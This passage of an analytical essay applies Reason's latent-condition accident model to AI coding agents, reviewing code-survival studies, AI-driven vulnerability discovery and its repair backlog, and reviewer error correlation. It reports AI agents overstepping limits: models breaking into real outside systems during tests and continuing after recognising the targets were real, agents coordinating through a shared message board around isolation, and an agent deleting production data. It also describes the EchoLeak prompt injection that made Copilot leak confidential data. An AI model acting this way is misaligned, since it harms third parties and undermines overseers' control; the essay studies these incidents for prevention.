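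A line gets a bug fix only after somebody has found the bug, so the 46% could mean that agents make more mistakes, or that people find agents' mistakes sooner, perhaps because they trust the code less. Only more mistakes would increase the inflow of hazards, whereas finding them sooner would be an improvement in the finding rate.

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, found a more favourable result. They followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. The agent code came mainly from Copilot, Codex and Devin, with a little from Cursor and Claude Code. When every pull request counted equally, developers modified agents' lines at about 0.83 times the rate of human lines in the same projects. When every line counted equally, the difference was not statistically significant. Developers modified the code for similar purposes, with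 bug fixes making up 35.6% of modifications to agent code and 32.5% of those to human code.

Measuring changed code by lines gives a very different result from measuring it by pull requests because a few pull requests are enormous. In an example from Rahman and colleagues, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, while 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that has changed is then 91% when measured by lines and 1% when measured by pull requests.

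The same team's *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) then tested how much such choices affect the result by running 88 versions of the analysis on the same 215 projects. In nearly all versions, developers kept code from supervised agents, mostly Copilot, at least as long as human code. Devin works with less supervision, and when the analysis treated every line as independent evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed developers modifying its code sooner than human code. But lines in one project often change together in a single commit. Once the analysis allowed for that, only 3 of the 22 comparisons showed this difference, no more than chance would produce.

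They also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data. Like Xia and Miller, they found no significant difference in overall maintenance, but whether agent code received more corrective work depended on how they identified bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judges (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while language models scored about 0.7, roughly as well as two people agree. Xia and Miller used rules and passed the unclear cases to a language model, and their method agreed very well (0.94) with one author's labels on 100 commits. The 46% may therefore be right for the projects Xia and Miller studied, but it is not yet a firm estimate for agents in general.

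| Study | Code studied | Tools | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 196,212 pull requests at one company, to April 2026 | Cursor, Claude Code | The same developers before they used AI, and colleagues | Twice the volume; reverts and quick fixes flat |
| Liu and colleagues | 302,579 commits in 6,299 projects, to March 2026 | Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini, Devin | The same files before each commit; no human group | 9.1% of commits add a fault; 22.7% of faults remain |
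| Xia and Miller | All lines added in 182 projects, May 2025 to May 2026 | Claude Code and other agents | Human lines in the same projects | Similar maintenance overall; 46% more corrective work |
| Rahman and colleagues, first study | 648,959 lines in 215 projects, to December 2025 | Mainly Copilot, Codex and Devin | Human lines in the same projects | Agents' lines not modified sooner |
| Rahman and colleagues, re-analysis | 854,139 lines in the same projects | The same | The same, in 88 versions | Supervised agents' code kept at least as long; Devin's result depends on the method |

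These studies identify the tool but not the exact model behind it. The code in both studies by Rahman's team comes from pull requests opened by August 2025, before Opus 4.5 existed. In general, researchers measuring latent conditions need a long follow-up to see weaknesses that emerge slowly, but the longer they wait, the older the models they are judging.

People also give agents different work from what they do themselves. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) used a detector to find AI-written code in the 1,000 leading GitHub projects. It reports that this code was concentrated in tests, documentation and other routine code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and the settings that matter for security. Because the agents' work was easier, a fault rate similar to people's would not mean that agents are as careful. Where review was shallow, AI-introduced defects lasted longer and spread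 to more files.

### Published vulnerabilities

Some latent conditions become known when researchers or attackers find them and somebody publishes a warning. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* lists published vulnerabilities that AI-written code introduced. It listed 78 from May 2025 to 24 March 2026, and rated 43 of them high or critical. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, the monthly count rose from 6 in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March.

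The rise is steep, but it doesn't show which of the two factors is responsible. More AI-written code would produce it even if each change were as safe as before. Better tracing would also produce it, as would the passing of time, because a weakness from mid-2025 has had longer to be noticed. The 78 cases found among the 46,831 security advisories that the laboratory scanned also don't show that AI causes few vulnerabilities. Hanqing Zhao of the laboratory told The Register, for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure*, that the team could not detect AI involvement in the remaining cases. He estimated that the true number was 5 to 10 times higher than the tracker finds.

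### Court filings and clinical notes

Outside software, an error in a document can be a latent condition, triggered when a reader relies on it. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief in March 2023 citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers could not find the decisions, and in June the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. The invented citations lasted only weeks because the opposing side in a lawsuit has good reason to check them. A made-up reference in a scientific paper may last longer, since there is no opposing side to look it up.

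Errors in a medical record may go uncaught because the next doctor normally reads it to act on it, not to check it. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation*, had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes against consultation transcripts. They found invented material in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those errors to be major, meaning that they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. If the errors were spread evenly, about one in eight notes of twenty sentences would contain a major one. These rates are averages over 18 versions of the system, some much worse than others. With better prompts, major errors fell below the rates earlier research reported for human note-takers.

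AI-written notes may be no more hazardous than human ones, at least when the system is well set up. The comparison is indirect because the human figures come from separate studies of different consultations. An invented allergy in a note has no effect until a doctor has to choose a drug, and by then it may have been copied into several later notes.

### Harm that arrives later

None of these studies measures harm that an AI-written change made possible and a later event triggered. Scanners find weaknesses, and version histories show which ones somebody repaired. To measure the harm, researchers would have to trace a set of accidents back to the changes that made them possible, including changes made by humans as well as by agents. If an accident required two weaknesses, they would have to count it under both.

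The follow-up periods are also short. The longest comparison with human code covers about a year, and an ordinary vulnerability lasts far longer.

The data leave out some weaknesses. Liu's team and Rahman's team both excluded configuration and documentation files because their tools were meant for source code. In the online shop, everything the agent did except deleting the table would have been in those files. The access token at PocketOS was not a code fault either.

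Finding a weakness in code does not show whether it has ever caused a failure. In December 2024, Devin added a request to an outside service without a time limit for the reply, so the program could wait forever if the service stopped answering. Liu and colleagues found the request still in place in the project's latest version, but their method cannot show whether any program has ever hung because of it.

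## Can organisations find and remove latent conditions in time?

Reason thought organisations could find and remove latent conditions in time, given enough access to the system and enough knowledge of it. Part of this claim got a large test in 2026, when AI systems searched old software for flaws that had been there for years. They found thousands, and repairs have fallen far behind. Searches of this kind would also have missed most of what the agent left in the online shop.

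### Four feedback loops

Managers can deal with latent conditions only if someone reports them. Reason described four feedback loops that could provide this information. Nearly every organisation has the first, reports of accidents and injuries, but these arrive after the harm. The second, audits of unsafe acts, would give earlier warning because they record risky behaviour whether or not it has caused harm, but Reason observed that the results usually reached only the lower, supervisory levels. The other two would report on latent conditions higher up in the organisation, but he rarely saw them in place.

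Monitoring what agents do is the nearest thing to an audit of unsafe acts. At OpenAI, the information from the 27 June alert seems to have stopped below the leaders who handled the outage a week later, about where Reason would have expected. Anthropic's review of its old test runs was also an audit of acts. To find an open connection that no model had used, Anthropic would have had to examine the test machines themselves, which falls under Reason's two rarer loops.

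Searching code for dormant flaws belongs to those loops too, because the searcher looks for the weakness itself, whether or not anyone has exploited it.

### Flaws that had been there for decades

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so capable of breaking into computers that the company gave it only to selected partners and open-source developers. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model searches for flaws. Many copies of it run in environments cut off from the internet, each with a program, its source code and a one-paragraph request to find a security vulnerability. Each copy concentrates on a different file, so that they don't all find the same flaw. It reads the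 code, guesses at a flaw, runs the program to test the guess and writes a report with a demonstration. Another copy then judges whether the report is "real and interesting".

Many of the flaws were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Flaws this old support the suspicion that the true finding rate is below the 0.47% a week implied by Alexopoulos and colleagues' data.

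A harmless choice can become a latent condition. FFmpeg, a widely used library for processing video, keeps a table of which part of a picture, or "slice", each small block belongs to. The highest number the table can hold is 65,535, and in 2003 a programmer used it to mean "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices has no such limit, but ordinary video has only a handful of slices per picture, so the counter never reaches 65,535. In 2010 a reorganisation of the code turned this mismatch into a vulnerability. A picture with 65,536 slices would now make the program write outside its own memory. Fuzzers and human reviewers missed this for 16 years. Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to do much with it beyond causing a crash.

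The mismatch has the same structure as the shop's time limit in the version where finance later moved the billing run. Finding it required knowing the code well, which was Reason's condition.

### Checking and repairing

Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update of 22 May, that progress on software security used to be limited by how quickly people could find vulnerabilities, and was now limited by how quickly they could verify, disclose and patch them. This claim can be tested against the company's public dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, sent the 22 May figures to a security mailing list, and Anthropic (2026) last updated the dashboard on 2 November.

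| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found in open-source software | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not yet repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers, the people who look after open-source projects, received about 149 reports a week between the two dates and repaired about 23, so their backlog tripled. At that rate, clearing the backlog of 4,458 reports would take nearly four years even if no more arrived. The true backlog is smaller, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check and some of them are wrong. Even if half of the backlog needed no repair, the rest would take almost two years.

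Possible flaws must be checked before they can be repaired, and this checking is a bottleneck. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws, about 17%. They confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) states that this figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. It also defines the 37,966 as crashes and hypotheses counted before any human review. The number of real flaws is therefore unknown. The firms also give priority to the findings that look most serious, so the confirmation rate may be different for the rest.

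Outside critics have raised further doubts about the figures. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has compared the dashboard with Anthropic's ledger, which lists individual findings. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he counted 7,349 entries in November, of which 1,654 were duplicates, 419 were withdrawn and only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic reveals a finding's details only after a waiting period, which may explain part of the gap between 217 and 629. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 reports from the programme and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

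Repairs go faster when the code's owner makes them. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in its first three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies repairing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

Giving maintainers a drafted fix with each bug report also seems to help. Wolf and Cochran's *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and its parent company Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings in six open-source projects to 99 checked reports. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software* puts the number of raw findings at 9,791. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), seven researchers spent about two days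 per project reproducing the flaws by hand and drafting fixes. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99, compared with about 12% of Anthropic's reports. The comparison is not a fair test, since the pilot was much smaller and the projects had agreed to take part.

Only 14 of those 55 repairs had reached an official release, and most users still have a flaw until its repair is released. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026), the guest calls such cases "backport gaps", meaning that a security fix is in a project's main code but missing from a version people use. Once a repair is released, users still have to install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) reports on an IBM and Red Hat review that cites a half-life of 358 days for known flaws in third-party software. At that pace, organisations remove about 1.35% of the remaining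 flaws each week.

A flaw also becomes more dangerous once people know about it. In October 2026 two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used across much of the web, led Japan's finance ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation to take services offline as a precaution. Ondřej Surý, who prepares PHP for two Linux systems, told The Indian Express (*Who keeps the internet running*) that details leaked before the planned release. People began using AI to look for the flaws, and the maintainers had to bring the release forward by a day. Reason treated finding a latent condition as the hard part of dealing with it, but after a software flaw is found and published, attackers may still exploit it before it is fixed.

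### What a search of code leaves out

The published findings on Anthropic's dashboard are flaws in code, such as writing outside a program's memory, injected database commands and faulty login checks. Carlini and colleagues say they focused on memory errors partly because a standard tool can confirm them. All 112 Firefox bugs that an earlier model reported to Mozilla were real. A search works well when an automatic test can show whether something is wrong, but most latent conditions that agents leave in settings and documents have no such test.

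The method for choosing files shows the difference. The model first rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs, and Carlini and colleagues give a file that only defines some constants as an example of a 1. The shop's six-hour time limit is a constant, and whether it is wrong depends only on when the billing run starts, which is in another job's settings.

Excess permissions are probably the easiest of these conditions to search for, because a program can compare the rights an agent or job holds with the rights it has used. The comparison would have flagged the PocketOS access token, which could delete production data but was used to manage domain names. It also produces false alarms, such as flagging a right that the accounts department uses only once a year.

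A wrong record looks like a correct one, so someone has to compare it with an independent source to find the error. Asgari and colleagues could count the invented sentences in clinical notes because they had transcripts of the consultations. A hospital that keeps only the notes cannot repeat this check, so its staff would have to ask the patient whether a recorded allergy is real.

Misleading procedures may be the hardest to find. The runbook's advice to ignore the alarm was correct on an ordinary night, so a reviewer would have to ask what the alarm was for to see the flaw. Rehearsing the procedure on simulated month-end data would also expose it. In the high-reliability organisations that Reason admired, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, people continually rehearse familiar failures and try to imagine new ones.

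Because of these gaps, the 2026 searches are strong evidence for Reason's claim only for latent conditions that are code flaws with a clear test. They provide little evidence about other latent conditions.

### Reviewers that share the writer's errors

Many organisations now use one model to check another's work. The check adds more when the two models make different mistakes. Suppose agents make 100 faulty changes and one reviewer catches 80. If a second reviewer also catches 80% and its misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, about four faulty changes remain. If it misses the same ones, all 20 remain and the second review adds nothing.

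Language models tend to make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. Both studies used benchmark questions, so they don't measure how many faulty code changes a similar reviewer would miss, but they suggest that multiplying the miss rates of several AI reviewers underestimates the chance that all of them miss a fault.

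The Glasswing programme offers some indirect evidence on who makes a useful checker. Carlini and colleagues reported that contractors hired by Anthropic agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89% of 198 cases. In September, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Claude had rated 91.5% of one set of findings high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. The two samples are different, so some of the disagreement may come from which findings they contain. But maintainers know how people use their software and which parts an attacker can reach, and Claude's report did not include that information.

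Automatic repair raises the same problem. In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026), GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira says its repair agent reruns the detection tools and the project's own tests after each fix. This is a good check that the reported weakness has gone, but it would miss a new weakness that the tools cannot detect and the tests do not cover. Oliveira also claims that customers using an earlier version fixed their backlog of security problems four times as fast as people without it. This is the vendor's own figure, and it doesn't show how many fixes introduced new weaknesses.

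### People with too much to read

People often know useful things about a system that a model doesn't, but they run out of time. A contributor from OpenSSL, the encryption library, writes in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People* that the project received about nine security reports and enquiries a month in 2025 and now receives as many as 70. In the past twelve months, just over 400 vulnerability reports led to 43 published vulnerabilities. The rest still needed expert attention, sometimes more than the real vulnerabilities did, because proving that something can't be exploited is often harder than proving that it can.

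A maintainer of the image-processing software ImageMagick told the GitHub pilot that reading and understanding one security report takes between 30 minutes and an hour. At 70 reports a month, that would take 35 to 70 hours before any repairs, which is more spare time than a volunteer with a full-time job has.

These figures measure how much people have to read, and the earlier ones on thinner review at one company measured how often they read. Neither set shows what share of faults a tired reviewer catches. An organisation could find out by inserting a few harmless known faults among the changes and counting how many the reviewers flag at normal load and at double load. Without such a test, the record doesn't distinguish a reviewer who approves everything from one who has carefully checked everything.

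Some help can come from outside. Reason describes how, when an air traffic controller has too many aircraft on screen, colleagues gather quietly behind the chair, point at danger spots, and drift away when the load eases. The six projects in the GitHub pilot got similar help from the researchers, but only once, while an air traffic control unit always has the extra people in the building.

### Measures that change the stock

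The simplest measure is to admit no more than people can check, and open-source projects have already had to do this with security reports. curl ended its bug bounty, which paid for reports, and stopped accepting security reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. It began accepting them again on 3 August. According to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem* (2026), Google closed its reward programme for open-source flaws to new submissions from 1 October, after a rise in invalid reports. Some maintainers also asked Anthropic to slow down.

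Limiting reports protects the people who do the repairs, but it does not reduce the stock of latent conditions, and a real flaw reported in July had to wait until August. Limiting changes would reduce the inflow of new ones. The nearest evidence for this is the correlation Xia and Miller found between unreviewed changes and heavier maintenance of agent code. Oliveira similarly advises companies with thousands of old security alerts to group the fixes, release them at a pace reviewers can manage, and expand only once serious risks are falling without too many new faults. He would also judge the result by how much serious exposure remains in the code, which amounts to measuring the stock, rather than by how quickly alerts close.

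Recording which agent and model version made each change takes little effort. It lets an organisation search for other errors of the same type, though it doesn't remove any latent condition by itself. If a reviewer finds that one agent reversed the logic of an access check, the reviewer can use the record to find every other check that the agent wrote. Lovable's faulty access guards show how useful that could be. Researchers who tried to count agents' commits and trace AI-made vulnerabilities found that current records are poor. No study has yet compared accident rates with and without such records.

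Unlike the other measures, an expiry date on permissions works without anyone having to find the weakness. If agents receive three needless permissions a week and each expires after 13 weeks, there can never be more than 39 at once. Without expiry dates or searches, there would be 156 after a year and 312 after two. A short-lived token on the PocketOS machine might well have expired before the agent came across it.

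A permission that somebody still needs may expire on the last night of the month and stop a job. But that failure is immediate and visible, and staff can renew the permission the next morning. The organisation would be accepting a few small active failures in return for fewer latent conditions. Runbook entries could also expire unless a person confirms them every three months. The case for expiry with agents rests on arithmetic and individual accidents, not on a direct test.

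An organisation can estimate what its reviewers miss by carefully rechecking a random sample of finished work. If 2% of changes leave a latent condition, a random sample of 50 changes has about a 64% chance of including at least one such change. Sampling is much less likely to catch rare events. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in six of 141,006 runs. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including one of the six, so Anthropic had to go through all the runs.

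Two reviewers who search independently can estimate how many latent conditions they have both missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 latent conditions in a system, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the conditions on the first list, so the second list probably contains about half of all the conditions, and the total is about 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain undiscovered. This comes close to the general indicator of a system's health that Reason asked for in 1990. But the estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to miss the same conditions, because their lists then overlap too much. With 14 conditions on both lists, the estimated total falls to about 21, the number they have found together, which suggests that none remain. Two similar models would tend to produce this error.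 The many duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are therefore weak evidence that few flaws remain.

### What an incident report should contain

Ezell and colleagues propose that accident reports give the exact model and system version, the agent's tools and what they allowed it to do, and the non-sensitive parts of the activity log. They also propose that developers keep the complete logs, including the model's written reasoning, a record of what changed with each new model version, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. Investigators could ask for these records.

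Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for fuller reports with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that caused the assistant to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the vulnerability and Microsoft fixed it. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the software around the model had not filtered the instructions. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's request or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway, and the two explanations call for different remedies. The case does not show that fuller reports would prevent accidents, and this has not been tested.

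The proposal also has a problem with latent conditions, which may cause harm only after the logs are deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation becomes necessary. Their example of current practice is Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and longer for detected violations of its rules. The shop's wrong invoices went out about three weeks after the agent's work, so under that default an investigator would have had perhaps a week to ask for the log. For a typical software vulnerability, the log would be deleted long before anyone found the flaw. Until an incident happens, nothing prompts anyone to extend the period.

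Ezell and colleagues partly anticipate this by suggesting longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when agents can make purchases. At less cost, organisations could also keep a short permanent entry for every change, recording the agent, the model version, the task and the reason for the change. The entry would hold much less private information than a full log, but would still let an investigator learn that an agent had written the runbook entry after trial runs in the middle of the month.

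### Denial, repair and reform

Reason warned that feedback makes a system safer only if somebody acts on it in time. He borrowed a classification from the sociologist Ron Westrum, which divides organisations' responses into denial, repair and reform. Denial can mean punishing the people who report a problem, or keeping them on while disputing what they saw. Repair means admitting the problem but treating it as local, for example by disciplining an operator or modifying the one piece of equipment that failed, sometimes with reassuring publicity. Reform means accepting that the problem is general and either acting on it everywhere or reorganising the system.

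OpenAI's first reactions to its agents' message board were not denial in Westrum's sense, since nobody disputed that the board existed. The changes of 5 and 6 July were mostly repair, because they dealt with the particular routes agents had used. Ending the shared credential for new workloads was closer to reform, because it removed a weakness common to many agents.

OpenAI took a step towards reform when it published its report on the Hugging Face attack and opened the transcripts to outside researchers, because other companies can now look for the same weakness. But it also described the causes as a rare confluence of events, and a company that believes this about an accident has little reason to change anything except the factors that combined.

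Anthropic's response began as reform by this standard, since it treated an accident at another company as a sign that it might have the same problem and searched all its comparable runs. The remedies it named were to check every route to the internet before a test, watch the logs live and read transcripts more closely. These apply to every future evaluation, not only the three that went wrong, but they apply only to evaluations. Two of the three victims learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. A better test network also would not fix the separate problem of models continuing after they recognised that their targets were real.

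Whether a fix is a repair or a reform can depend on who else has the weakness. Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions through its API. This modified one piece of equipment, which is Westrum's example of a repair, but it covered all of Railway's customers, including those whose agents had not yet found a token. For OpenAI, the comparable step would be to list every service that supposedly isolated agents share and test each one, starting with those that no agent is known to have misused.

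## Do the criticisms of Reason's model weaken it for AI agents?

The advice to look for weaknesses before they do harm comes from Reason's account of accidents, which other safety researchers have disputed for more than twenty years. Most of their criticisms apply to his Swiss cheese picture. An organisation can drop that picture and still ask whether an agent's change did harm at once or left a latent condition. Two of the criticisms, about remote causes and gradual drift, also affect that question.

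### A row of dominoes

In the 1930s the safety writer H. W. Heinrich compared an accident to five falling dominoes, running from a person's ancestry and social environment to an injury. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson wrote that Reason had reinvented this model with slices of cheese. Larouzee and Le Coze report a milder criticism from Erik Hollnagel, another safety researcher, who classed the model as "complex linear" because it includes latent conditions and management but still combines them along a line. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* also lists Reason's model beside Heinrich's as a chain of events.

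Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, answers that the domino model and Reason's model rely on different ideas of cause. In a row of dominoes, the fall of the first is sufficient to bring down the last if nothing interferes. In Reason's model, the failure of one defence does not make the next one fail. Each failure is a necessary cause, because the accident would not have happened if that defence had worked, but none is sufficient. Any accident has countless necessary causes, including the victim going to work that day, so Hopkins advises investigators to focus on the ones somebody can control.

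This describes the PocketOS accident well. The access token had too much power and Railway's deletions were instant, but the first weakness did not cause the second. The accident happened when one request involved both.

The answer works less well for conditions that only make an error more likely, such as the Herald's docking schedule or the false statement in Anthropic's test prompts that the models had no internet access. Investigators could not repeat the Herald's departure from Zeebrugge many times to measure the schedule's effect, but they can do this with an agent. Suppose they rebuild the test network and run the model 1,000 times with the false statement and 1,000 times without it, and it attacks an outside company in 40 runs with the statement and 10 without it. The statement would then have quadrupled the risk, though attacks can happen without it.

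The criticism that Reason's model is linear is fairer where causes feed back on themselves. In OpenAI's shared service, one agent's note drew replies from other agents, and the replies made the service more useful to later agents. Reason's diagram of an arrow passing through a row of slices can't show that loop, but the notes were still latent conditions.

### Defences that fail together

Leveson also objected that the model assumes independent defences, so that the holes line up only by chance. This assumption can make a system look far safer than it is. If three independent defences each fail once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. But if a single cause, such as a stolen administrator password, disables all three once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about once in 1,000 attempts, a thousand times as often.

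Hopkins concedes in a footnote that defences are often not fully independent, and that the collapse of one sometimes brings down the rest, but he says this is not the model's fault. In his view, major accidents happen because defences that should have been in place were missing, for reasons that lead back to the organisation, and seldom result from an extremely improbable coincidence. A drawing that Reason published in 1997 supports this reading because it shows the holes arising from conditions in the workplace and the organisation, where one decision can weaken several defences. The simpler drawing that became famous omits those sources.

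Leveson's objection therefore applies to Reason's Swiss cheese drawing, and agents make it more pressing. The PocketOS backups gave no protection because the request that deleted the data also deleted them. In the online shop, one agent could change both the gap between the two jobs and the alarm that would have warned of an overlap. An organisation could list everything that one agent or credential can change, and count all the defences on that list as one. Reviewers that share the writer's errors should also be counted as one defence. The agent's individual changes should still be sorted in the same way.

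### What people see in the picture

Larouzee and Le Coze quote Reason's 2006 concession that the Swiss cheese model is "irrefutable by standard scientific methods". People who say they know the model well also disagree on what it shows. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) collected 159 usable questionnaires at a conference on health care quality and through related websites, and analysed the 85 from respondents who said they knew the model well. Respondents saw the drawing with its main labels hidden and ticked the statements they thought fitted it. Most (72%) recognised a slice as a barrier that protects patients, but only 33% ticked that a hole could be a latent error, and 20% that it could be an unsafe act. Asked how to make the system safer, 89% would plug a hole, but only 32% would add a slice.

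On average the respondents gave 15.3 "correct" answers out of 23, by Perneger's own judgment of what was correct. That score is inflated because he counted an unticked wrong statement as a correct answer. Twelve of the 23 statements were wrong, so a person who ticked nothing would have scored 12. The respondents ticked fewer than half of the statements that did fit the model. They were volunteers and the questionnaire was untested, so the exact percentages mean little, but people who regularly use the picture clearly read it in different ways.

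Larouzee and Le Coze think this looseness is part of why the picture succeeded, because people from different professions can all use it. The looseness may help in a meeting, but it is a drawback for an organisation that wants two reviewers to put the same agent's change in the same category. *Hot cheese* offers a redrawn model with more realistic layers of defence, in response to complaints that Reason's is too simple and static. A better drawing might do well in a survey like Perneger's, but that survey tested how people read a drawing and did not ask them to sort real events into active failures and latent conditions.

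Experiments can test the distinction between latent conditions and active failures. Reason suggested in 1990 that it would count against the distinction if investigators could recognise latent conditions only after an accident. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 agent changes, without knowing what happened later, and mark 50 as leaving a latent condition. Over the next two years, investigators trace 20 accidents to these 1,000 changes. Random marking would catch about one of the 20. If the reviewers' marks catch ten, they can recognise latent conditions in advance, but if the marks catch only one or two, Reason's fear was justified. The test needs a record of every change and its author, which software projects already keep for most of their code.

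### How far back to look

Reason himself had doubts about the search for latent conditions, writing in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes distant in time and place from the accident. Young and colleagues list further reasons he gave at two conferences in 2003. Remote factors explain little about any particular accident, many systems share them, and managers usually cannot change them. They also do not distinguish accidents from normal operation, because they are present in both.

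Young and colleagues feared that investigations were turning into "a desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders". Their main example is a Boeing 747 that ran off the end of a waterlogged runway in Bangkok in September 1999, without serious injuries. The captain had told the first officer to abandon the landing and climb away. About four seconds later, he pulled back the thrust levers without saying anything or taking over the controls. The official investigators, who followed Reason's model, found deficiencies in the airline's procedures and training for wet runways. Young and colleagues argue that the captain's act set off the accident and that the investigators should have concentrated on explaining it. They even claim that if the act was irrational, none of the latent failures is relevant. That does not follow, because the aircraft still had to stop on a wet runway, and better procedures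 might have helped it stop.

Their warning applies to agents. An inquiry into Anthropic's break-ins that stopped at the open internet connection would not explain why, in some runs, Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after working out that its targets were real. As with the captain, investigators have to ask why the front line acted as it did, even when they have found a convincing latent condition further back.

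Research on military software has drawn the opposite criticism, that it does not trace the causes of accidents back far enough. *Machine Failing* (2024) describes two theories that earlier writers applied to military AI. Normal accident theory holds that accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and one expert on AI governance expected the problem to be especially acute in military uses of AI. High reliability theory holds that some organisations manage hazardous technology well, and scholars have proposed it as a guide to handling autonomous weapons. *Machine Failing* objects that both theories cover what armed forces do with software once they have it, and neglect the designers and contractors who made most of the safety decisions earlier.

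One of its examples is the Patriot missile battery that failed to stop a missile at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, late in the Gulf War. The missile killed 28 soldiers. A timing error made the battery's tracking less precise the longer its computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the computer that long without a restart.

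The timing error was remote from the launch site, yet anyone who knew of it could have named the defence it weakened and the trigger that would make it matter. Being able to name both is a better test of relevance than distance. An inquiry into an agent's accident could trace the causes back to a company's real hurry to adopt AI, but that hurry weakens no particular defence, whereas an understaffed review team does. Reason's complaint that remote factors are also present on ordinary days is less damaging, because it is true of every latent condition. The PocketOS token, for example, had too much power for as long as it existed.

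Hopkins defends looking back from the accident, which critics say leads to hindsight bias. He agrees that this is a danger when the purpose is to assign blame, but thinks hindsight is a virtue when the purpose is prevention, because it reveals what the people involved could not know. The two purposes may be hard to separate after an accident involving an AI agent, because the customer, the cloud provider and the developer could all be reading the same report to find out who should pay.

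### Drift

Like Hollnagel and Leveson, Sidney Dekker wants a different approach to safety. He argues that disasters can grow out of "small banalities and subtleties of normal work". Larouzee and Le Coze connect this idea of drift with the engineer Jens Rasmussen, who held that people continually adapt to their circumstances, usually with good results and sometimes with bad ones. Even if nothing breaks, many reasonable adaptations can add up to a dangerous pattern that nobody chose.

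Dekker doubts the value of analysing past accidents because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins replies that investigators do not have to predict anything and need only find conditions without which the accident would not have happened. This is a fair answer about prediction, but it assumes that there is a distinct condition to find. Reason's change of wording from "failure" to "condition" partly meets the objection, since a condition can result from a decision that was correct at the time, but some decision or action must still have introduced it.

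Agents can easily produce a case without one. In the online shop, the original two-hour limit left an hour between the copying job and the billing run. Suppose that over a year the manager asks an agent five times to stop the job from timing out, and each time the agent adds fifteen minutes to the limit. After the fourth change the job still has to stop by four o'clock, when the billing run starts, but after the fifth it can run until a quarter past. Under the sorting questions, the first four changes create no weakness and the fifth creates a latent condition, although all five are alike. A different session of the agent may have made each change, with no knowledge of the others.

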